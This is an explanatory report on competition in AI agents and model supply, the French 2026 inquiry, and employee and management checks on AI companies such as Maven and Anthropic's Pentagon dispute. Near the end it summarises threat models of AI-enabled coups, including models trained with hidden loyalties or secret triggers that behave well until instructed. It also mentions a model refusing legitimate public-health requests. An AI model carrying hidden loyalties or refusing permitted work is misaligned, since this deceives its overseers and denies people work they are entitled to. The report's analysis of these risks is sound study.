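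On present evidence, agents help newcomers most with building a product, which is no longer the main obstacle for most of them. Zero Human Corp had seven products and almost no buyers. Base44 had users but wanted the scale that Wix could give it, and Medvi sold something that people were already searching for. An established company can offer an agent-built product to its existing customers the day it is built.

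Agents that shop for customers could change this. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that such agents could make it much easier to search, compare and negotiate. A person looking for accounting software may consider three well-known names, while an agent could read the terms of 300 and pick one the person has never heard of. They also expect new problems, such as sellers receiving more automated enquiries than they can handle. And a newcomer that reached its customers this way would depend on the company that runs the agent, much as websites came to depend on Google.

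## AI agents as a gateway to other services: the French inquiry of 2026

If people let AI agents choose what they buy and read, the companies that run the agents will influence which businesses get customers. On 8 January 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into how much competition those companies face. It published its findings in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion that doesn't rule on whether any company broke the law.

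### The consultation and the shopping experiment

About 40 companies and organisations answered the authority's questions between January and March. The authority also held hearings with Google, OpenAI, retailers and others, and consulted competition authorities abroad. It quotes many of the written answers without saying who wrote them, so a reader can't tell whether a complaint about Google, for example, came from a competitor. It left out the relationship between AI agents and search engines, which matters a lot for Google. It uses "AI agent" broadly, to include chatbots that only answer questions.

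In May 2026 the authority ran an experiment to see where agents get their shopping advice. It used an AI system to write 350 questions from imaginary customers about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels, and its staff checked them. For the 200 questions about electronics and appliances, it added a follow-up asking for offers with prices from French shops. It put all 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini with web search on, and recorded which websites they used.

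| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Site consulted most for first questions | Reddit, 87% of questions | YouTube, 19% |
| Site consulted most for follow-ups | Reddit, 86% | Idealo, a price-comparison site, 87% |
| Different sites used for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites used for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

(The authority gives 49% for Reddit in the follow-ups, but it seems to have divided by 350 questions instead of 200.)

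ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for most of its answers but cited it only twice, so users saw little of what had shaped the advice. The two systems also relied on different websites, which means a shop could be prominent in one and invisible in the other. An agent typically shows a handful of offers, while a page of search results has about ten links, so being left out by an agent harms a shop more.

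The authority warns that the results have no statistical significance. It also used developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. YouTube belongs to Google, but the authority didn't design the experiment to test whether Gemini favours Google's own services.

French online shops still get less than 5% of their visitors from AI agents. Some companies told the authority that this share could approach 25% by 2030. At the time of the opinion, no agent available to the French public could complete a purchase by itself.

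### What the 84% share counts

According to the authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026. It took the figure from a news article about data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the details:

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
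| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% |

Dividing each number of users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. The 84% is therefore a share of monthly users, as The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) also describes it. It appears to count a person twice if they use both ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone whose agents work all day. The figure doesn't measure revenue or how heavily software makers use each company's models.

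The three shares alone give a concentration index (HHI) of about 3,030, far above the American threshold of 1,800. Akimitsu's figure for the use of leading models was about 1,150. The two calculations measure different things, but they suggest that the market for reaching consumers is much more concentrated than the market for models. Google counted more than 900 million Gemini users in May. Using that number would raise Gemini's share to about 34% and leave the index almost unchanged.

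### Why entry is easier than expansion

A company can launch an AI agent without training its own model. It can pay to use another company's model through an API, which lets one program call another. It can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on rented computers. In mid-2026, Amazon's cloud service offered more than 100 models and Google's offered more than 200. Amazon and Apple could afford to train leading models, but both use other companies' models in some products.

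Growth is harder, mainly because an agent needs users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. A newcomer has to persuade people to look for something else, and that is getting expensive. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that American advertising spending on generative AI more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic's rose more than tenfold. A deal with a platform owner may not solve the problem. According to press reports that the Autorité de la concurrence cites, OpenAI was disappointed by how little exposure ChatGPT got from being built into Apple's Siri.

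User data gives large companies a further advantage. A company with many users can see which answers satisfy them and use this to improve its agent. A company with its own search engine is also better at finding reliable, current information. The authority thinks data is a smaller obstacle for specialised business agents, because these can work from the customer's own files.

The authority also mentions the cost of complying with regulation and the difficulty of connecting an agent to other companies' services. It considers the cost of inference a particularly serious obstacle, and cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a complex task performed by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a chatbot's answer in 2023. At that price, a newcomer with a million free users who each requested one such task a day would pay $438 million a year.

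Inference costs rise with every task, unlike the cost of writing a program, so size alone doesn't make each user cheaper to serve. Companies that can finance years of free use or that own chips and data centres have the advantage. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, all of which offer AI agents of their own.

AI agents lack the direct network effects that protect social networks from competitors, because a person gains nothing directly when a friend starts using the same agent. A new provider therefore doesn't have to win over a whole group of friends at once. Agents do have indirect network effects, since an agent with many users attracts advertisers, as well as developers who connect their services to it.

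### The six recommendations

The authority's recommendations are addressed to regulators and companies, and none is binding:

1. Regulators should apply existing laws fully and try guidelines before new legislation, which should come from the EU if it proves necessary.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent makers. They should also check that users can choose agents other than the built-in one, and examine how agents rank services.
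3. Agent makers should have fair access to distribution, including the cloud companies' marketplaces for AI models. The European Commission should consider bringing these marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act.
4. Public bodies should help users compare agents, enforce consumer law and run technical tests.
5. Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users change agents without losing much information or functionality.
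6. The technical standards for shopping by agent should be open, so that no dominant company controls them.

The preference for existing law has some support. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* considers the Act's coverage sufficient for now because its rules for operating systems can protect rival agents, even though the Act doesn't list AI models.

The fifth recommendation deals with the difficulty of switching services, which AI agents make worse. An agent gives better answers when it remembers a person's projects and preferences, and the person loses that benefit by switching to another agent. Claude and Gemini now let new users ask their old assistant for a summary of what it has stored about them and paste it into the new one. But a voluntary recommendation may not be enough, because a company could instruct its assistant to refuse, and the companies with the most users have the strongest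 reason to do so.

The French inquiry may have come early enough to matter, because neither Google nor OpenAI yet controls how agents shop. Each company helped develop a standard that lets agents read shops' catalogues and place orders. According to PPC Land, a scan of more than 3 million websites found only 26 using Google's standard four months after its launch.

### How a model supplier can push out its own customers

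The companies that sell AI models to software makers also sell applications that compete with those makers' products. *AI Neutrality* (2026) compares this conflict of interest to those on earlier platforms. It creates a risk of foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from customers or from an input they need. A supplier can do this while still selling to a rival, by making the model slower for that rival, limiting how much text it accepts or holding back new features.

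Suppose a company's model powers a rival's coding tool with 10,000 users. The company earns $5 a month in model fees from each of them, and $15 from each user of its own tool. It slows the model down for the rival, and 1,000 users leave. If 600 of them switch to the company's own tool, it gains $10 on each and loses $5 on each of the other 400, a net gain of $4,000 a month. But if the rival then moves its remaining 9,000 users to another developer's model, the company loses $45,000 a month. The slowdown pays only if the chance of the rival changing models is below about 9%.

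Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turned this kind of trade-off into a formal model with four main assumptions:

- One company supplies the AI model and also sells its own application.
- The rival applications are identical and all use that company's model.
- An application's quality depends partly on how well the AI model is served and partly on the developer's own work.
- The supplier first sets the price of access and the quality of service for itself and its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and customers choose among the applications.

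The main result is a formula for the gap between the service the supplier gives its own application and the service it gives its rivals:

gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η / q] / γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model | 0.5 |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on its own application | 1.67 |
| S | Market share of the supplier's application | 0.4 |
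| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Price each rival pays for access | 0.2 |
| ρ | Chance that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| η | How strongly that chance responds to service quality | 1 |
| q | Service quality that rivals get | 0.8 |
| γ | How quickly better service becomes more expensive | 0.208 |

With these illustrative numbers, the first part of the formula, the supplier's gain from drawing customers to its own application, is 0.233. The second part, the access fees it loses when worse service keeps rivals away, is 0.2. The gain is larger, so the supplier discriminates. The gap in service quality is 0.033 / 0.208 = 0.16, with its own application getting 0.96 and its rivals 0.80. If the rivals' decisions responded twice as strongly to quality, the supplier would have no reason to discriminate.

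A higher access price also reduces the gap, because the supplier then earns more from each rival as a customer. A regulator that capped the access price without checking service quality could therefore make discrimination worse.

The weakest part of Besanson's model is its assumption of a single supplier. Besanson acknowledges that businesses have three major suppliers, and that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Besanson's model fits best where a developer has built a product around one AI model's particular features. When Besanson applied it to real companies, Google and OpenAI appeared to have the strongest incentives to discriminate. Anthropic's were weak in consumer products but stronger in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on Anthropic's models. These ratings depend partly on judgements about what values to use in the formula,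 so they are better for comparing risks than for measuring them.

### Access cut, limited and repriced

Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, is a well-known case of foreclosure. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to keep it for lasting customers. Windsurf regained its access to Claude after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought it. This suggests that Anthropic cut the access more because of OpenAI's expected purchase than because of the shortage.

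In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. AI companies' terms commonly ban customers from using a model to build a competitor. The Autorité de la concurrence points to a similar clause in OpenAI's terms that bars customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access for safety reasons, limiting its Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Besanson treats this as a separate kind of foreclosure, since a company outside the group couldn't buy the best model at any price. Even if the safety reason is genuine, the selected companies can still gain an advantage over their competitors.

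In the same month, Anthropic began charging business subscribers for the amount of text their agents process, on top of a fee for each user. The change had an ordinary commercial reason, since agents use far more computing power than chatbots, but it raises costs for customers whose employees use agents heavily.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and lifted the order a few weeks later. A European software maker can therefore lose access to a model it relies on even when the supplier wants to keep selling.

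### Meta's terms for AI assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp users could once message ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot in the app. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for the interface through which businesses use WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026 the terms barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant from using it, leaving Meta AI as the only general assistant in the app. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers.

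Meta said that it had built the interface for businesses that serve customers, and that chatbots strained its systems with the number of messages they sent. Other assistants were still available through their own apps and websites.

The Italian competition authority acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December 2025 to suspend the terms. The European Commission was also investigating. Meta then offered rival assistants access for a fee, but in April the Commission found that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban, according to PPC Land. At a hypothetical 5 cents per reply, a rival assistant's owner would pay about €180 a year for a user who receives ten replies a day and may pay nothing, while Meta would owe no outside company such a fee for Meta AI.

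On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, explained that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The Commission can impose such interim measures when a company has probably broken competition law and waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, but it seldom does so.

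The order came less than five months after the ban took effect, while Slack waited five years for the commitments on Teams. Interim measures are therefore the fastest tool that any authority has used in the cases so far. The risk is that the Commission may later conclude that Meta was entitled to set its terms. But Meta could then close the interface again, whereas an assistant developer that runs out of money while waiting for a decision may not return to the market.

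The Commission called WhatsApp an essential entry point for AI assistants to reach European consumers. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success, since its 50 million WhatsApp users are less than 5% of its monthly total. The claim is more plausible for a small, little-known assistant, and the order will matter most if the makers of such assistants use it.

### Personal agents as stronger gatekeepers

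OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for the general public since mid-2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, which argues that these agents could become stronger gatekeepers than today's platforms. A search engine gives users a list to choose from, and an app store sells only apps. A personal agent could choose the groceries, book the holiday, select the news and deal with government offices through a single conversation. The company that owns the agent would see more of a person's life than any one platform does now.

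If one or a few companies dominated, they could charge shops high commissions and favour the businesses that paid them. They could also use what they know about each person to set individual prices. Colville also describes a political danger, since the same companies would influence what people learn about public affairs and could threaten their access to essential services.

The institute expects established companies to win because they can connect an agent to products that people already use. It counts 29 such products at Google, from Gmail to Maps, and 18 at Microsoft. A newcomer's agent may be equally capable but unable to read the user's calendar.

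Colville accepts that the dangers are much smaller if users can easily change agents, so the argument depends on how hard switching turns out to be. An agent that holds years of preferences, passwords and payment details will be harder to leave than a search engine. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an earlier Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard on a related problem, argues that agents should either work on behalf of their users or make clear when they are working for a company.

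An agent also needs businesses to cooperate with it, and large ones can refuse. Amazon, which has its own shopping agent, has blocked agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity. In March 2026 an American court ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon, though the order is suspended during an appeal. Amazon says it is protecting its customers' data and experience, while Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. A small shop would lose too much business by turning agents away, so a dominant agent would probably have more power over small businesses than over large ones.

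### Competition between models

There is good evidence that no company has a secure lead in AI models. OpenAI was clearly ahead at the start of 2023, according to Stanford University research that the Autorité de la concurrence cites, and its competitors then closed the gap. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But the lead has changed hands within a small group. Meta's Muse Wonder scored only 44, although Meta can spend as much as almost anyone.

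The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that the price of language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Meta's Muse Ember, released in November, scored 36 on the same index at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. The OECD cautions that cheaper models don't necessarily make AI cheaper to use. If an agent needs ten times as much text to complete a task, the task costs twice as much even after an 80% price cut. Lower prices can also come from better chips and methods, so they aren't proof of strong competition unless profit margins are shrinking too.

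Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. The best ones, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models, but the authority notes that they often outperform older closed models. A company whose product doesn't need the latest abilities can download an open-weight model, and no supplier can later take it away or raise its price, though the company needs technical staff and computing power to run it. A company whose customers insist on the best coding model available doesn't have this option. The authority doubts whether open-weight models will be good enough to stay competitive in the long run.

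Many customers already use several models. According to Amazon, the French utility company Veolia uses nearly all the models on Amazon's marketplace. In the coding tool example, such a customer could easily move its 9,000 remaining users to another model, so a supplier that mistreated it would probably lose money. Foreclosure by model suppliers is therefore a danger for products built around one model, but not yet a general feature of the market.

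### Competition for users

Competition between models doesn't guarantee competition for consumers. Google might have the third-best model and still have the most popular agent, because it can put Gemini on billions of phones. Its payments for default placement had a similar effect in search, where people could always switch for free.

ChatGPT had more than half of the world's assistant users until January 2026 and 46.4% by the end of May. The leader can lose ground, but much of its rivals' gain went to Gemini, whose owner already controls a leading phone operating system, browser and search engine. Claude's 245 million users are better evidence that a newcomer can grow, since Anthropic owns none of these. OpenAI also reached a billion users without them, although it had the advantage of being first.

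Companies told the authority that people often use several agents, which is easy while the basic versions are free. Using several makes it harder for one company to lock them in. But a person who writes code with Claude and plans meals with ChatGPT may still find either one hard to replace. People may also be less inclined to keep several personal agents, because each works best when it has all of the user's messages, appointments and payment details. The best evidence on lock-in would be the share of people who moved everything from one personal agent to another, but these agents have been widely available for only a few months.

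## Google's Project Maven: employees as a check on a software company

In 2018, Google's employees restrained the company in about three months by objecting to a military contract that it could legally sign. Courts and competition authorities usually need years to restrain a software company.

### The protest of 2018

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google joined as a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Most Google employees learned of the work only when journalists reported it in March 2018. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), the project covered thousands of hours of footage from Iraq and Syria. Google called its part "nonoffensive" because its software would not fly drones or launch weapons. Google executives described Maven as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to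 grow to $250 million a year.

Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They wanted him to cancel the Maven contract and rule out future military work. About 4,000 people had signed the letter by April. By the start of June, it had more than 6,400 signatures and at least 13 people had resigned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Pressure also came from outside the company, including an open letter from more than 90 academics.

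On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but would keep working with the military in other areas.

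Giving in cost Google little money. Even $250 million a year was only about 0.2% of its parent Alphabet's 2018 revenue, while engineers who could build such systems were scarce and sought by competitors. The Defense Department could also look elsewhere. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. The protesters changed what Google did, but the military still got its software, and the data company Palantir went on to run a large part of the programme.

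### Later protests at Google and Microsoft

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract continued, and Google dismissed 28 people within days and more soon afterwards, saying they had disrupted other people's work. The protest group counted about 50 dismissals in all.

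In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Just over a year later, it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares the protest that followed with the one over Maven. The table adds Alphabet's staff numbers, about 85,000 in early 2018 and 190,000 at the end of 2025:

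| | Maven, 2018 | Gemini on classified networks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000, later more than 6,400 | Close to 600, later about 1,000 |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | 5%, later 7.5% | 0.3%, later 0.5% |
| Google's response | Let the contract end | Kept the contract and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

A Google researcher told Nolan that automation had made such protests harder by shrinking the industry's workforce. That can't be the main reason at Google, because Alphabet's workforce more than doubled between the two protests. A former employee who had resigned over Maven gave more convincing reasons. Redundancies had made people worry about their jobs, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff used to organise. Many employees didn't know about the 2026 deal. Google could also point out that its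 competitors had accepted the same terms.

Microsoft's staff had more success in 2025, with help from journalists. That August *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reports drew on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Employees who had protested for months over Microsoft's Israeli contracts then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. In September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud and AI services to the unit because its review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting.

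Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. It's hard to separate the effect of the protests from that of the press, but the leaks probably mattered more. Microsoft said its privacy commitments prevented it from looking at the unit's files, so the journalists could tell it things it couldn't learn from its own review.

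### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In the largest dispute of 2026, a company's management set the limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

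The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

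The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She didn't believe officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security days before the ban, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin struck down one of the two designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

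On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

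The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that it had planned to finish by the end of August, but removing Claude took longer because so many systems used it. One was Palantir's Maven Smart System, so the programme that Google's staff had refused to work on had come to rely on Claude.

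On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

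So far Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the department as a customer. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted terms like those Anthropic refused, so the department can still get AI for any lawful purpose. As with Maven, the work continued after one supplier withdrew. But this refusal was far more expensive, since Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

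A chief executive can refuse without collecting thousands of signatures, so management's refusal is quicker and firmer than a staff protest. But management's refusal also depends on who runs the company and how long they stick to their position. Google, for example, kept its pledge on weapons for less than seven years.

Some people would rather that neither staff nor management had this power. According to Lawfare, the government argued that hidden restrictions based on a company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. It's fair to object that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. But as Lin noted, a supplier that declines to sell for two purposes leaves the government free to buy from someone else. Whether the government may also punish the supplier is a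 harder question, and the two courts answered it differently under different laws.

### The argument that automation removes the check

Google's engineers had influence in 2018 because Google needed them. Several writers have turned that observation into a general argument about AI:

1. Powerful institutions need the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse to take part, or tell the public what is happening.
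3. AI reduces the number of people an institution needs.
4. Nothing equivalent takes their place.

If all four are true, the people who control AI systems will be able to do things that their staff would once have prevented. Three works from 2025 develop this reasoning in different ways.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes an unplanned loss of human influence. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over more of these roles, these institutions depend on people less. A government that gets most of its taxes from automated companies, for example, has more reason to listen to those companies and less to listen to voters who want to regulate them.

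*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses more on incentives and compares AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens' education and opinions because it doesn't need to tax their work. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that earn their money from AI to have the same reason to neglect people. Norway, the usual counterexample, already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil.

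In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warn of three ways AI could help people seize power deliberately. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train hidden loyalties into a model that others, including the military, then use. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself. In each case, the plotters would no longer need to persuade thousands of people to help.

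### Other restraints on companies

Companies depend on customers and investors as well as employees, and they have to obey courts. When OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms after Anthropic refused them, customers boycotted ChatGPT, staff objected and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. Investors did not abandon Anthropic over its refusal, and bought about $81 billion of its shares in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

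These restraints would still exist if a company replaced its staff with AI agents, but they would work less well. Customers can't boycott a practice they have never heard of, and it was insiders who exposed what Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers. Courts also need documents and witnesses. The government proved much of its case against Microsoft in the 1990s with emails between employees.

### How often staff prevail

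Employees can refuse to work on a project, but they seldom change the company's decision. Maven is the clearest success among these cases, and even there Google gave up very little. The protests over Nimbus and over Gemini's military use changed neither contract. An employer can replace a few people who resign, so a refusal works only when many skilled employees join it at once.

A count of protests leaves out the projects that managers never start because they expect staff to object. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. The contract was worth far more than Maven, and Google withdrew without another mass resignation. Nobody can measure this deterrence well, but the withdrawal suggests that staff had more influence than their open victories imply.

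A leak differs from a refusal because one person is enough. Suppose everyone who works on a secret project has a 1% chance of telling a journalist about it, independently of the others:

| People who know about the project | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Real people influence one another, and a company would choose its ten most trusted employees, so the true chance that a small group would keep a secret is probably higher. Automation could therefore weaken leaks as a check on the company even if open protests had never achieved anything.

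### How fast organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If so, institutions will depend on many people long after AI could in principle replace them, and legislators will have time to respond. The mixed results of companies run by AI agents support this view, as does the fact that the Pentagon needed seven months to carry out the president's order to remove one supplier's models.

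The delay may be much shorter for the projects that matter most. An army or a tax authority will take years to automate, but a company that builds AI agents can give them a single secret project without reorganising anything else. In the example above, cutting the team from 1,000 people to 100 raises the chance of secrecy from almost nothing to more than a third. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar point about misuse, arguing that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts.

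### Models that refuse

AI models could refuse some of the work that employees now have to refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such a model could be a more reliable check than employees, who risk their income and careers by refusing.

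But the company that trains the model can also train a version that refuses less. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models but does not fully apply to some specialised ones. Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision, so if one agrees to a harmful project, the others probably won't stop it. And a model that refuses doesn't necessarily tell anyone. For now, the constitution asks Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, so Claude can take the place of an employee who refuses to work on a project, but not of one who leaks it. This caution is reasonable because a model can misread a situation or believe forged evidence.

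Customers may prefer models that refuse less. Google's agreement with the Pentagon requires it to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to a lawyer who spoke to Nolan. In the Washington ruling, the judges accepted the fear that a model might refuse military tasks as a reason to exclude its supplier. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic arranged suitable access.

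Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to publish rules against helping with coups and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a separate centre of power, alongside people, governments and companies, with checks and balances among all four. Published rules would have an advantage over employees' consciences, because legislators could debate them and authorities could test whether models follow them. Testing the finished model would not be enough, because a developer could train it to behave well until it received a secret instruction. Inspectors would also need access to the training.

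## Lobbying on platform and AI laws in the United States

In 2022, the year the European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act, a similar American bill died without a vote in either chamber of Congress. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had campaigned against it. In 2025, several of the largest technology companies wanted Congress to override state laws on AI, but the Senate refused by 99 votes to 1. Large technology companies got what they wanted in the first case but not the second, so the two cases are a useful test of how far market power turns into political power.

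### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a group of competition bills after a 16-month investigation of the four companies. The most drastic, which could have forced platforms to sell businesses that competed with their own customers, passed by 21 votes to 20. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which had better prospects, passed by 24 to 20. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a Senate version by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley by 16 to 6, with five Republicans in favour.

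The bill applied to very large platforms whose owners were worth more than about $550 billion. It would have banned them from:

- favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on the platform
- using those businesses' non-public data to compete with them
- giving a business better placement only if it bought another service, such as Amazon's warehousing
- stopping users from removing preinstalled apps or changing defaults

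For several of these bans, the government would still have had to prove material harm to competition, which the European Commission doesn't have to do. A company could also have defended its conduct as necessary for security or privacy. A second bill, the Open App Markets Act, covered Apple's and Google's app stores and passed the Senate committee 20 to 2.

Neither bill reached the Senate floor. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, controlled the schedule and said the first one lacked the 60 votes needed to end debate, but Klobuchar and Grassley said they had the votes. Several Democrats wanted the bill reworded because they feared it would expose platforms to lawsuits for removing hate speech. Republicans won the House that November under leaders who opposed the bill, and the year-end spending law contained only two small antitrust measures, on merger fees and on where states can bring cases.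 Klobuchar and Grassley tried again in 2023 without success. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, still wanted Congress to pass the bill. It argued that dominant firms are most likely to lose their position, and to fight unfairly to keep it, during a change like the arrival of AI.

### What the companies spent and what they argued

Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that the four companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021. They and their allies also spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising, far more than the bill's supporters could afford.

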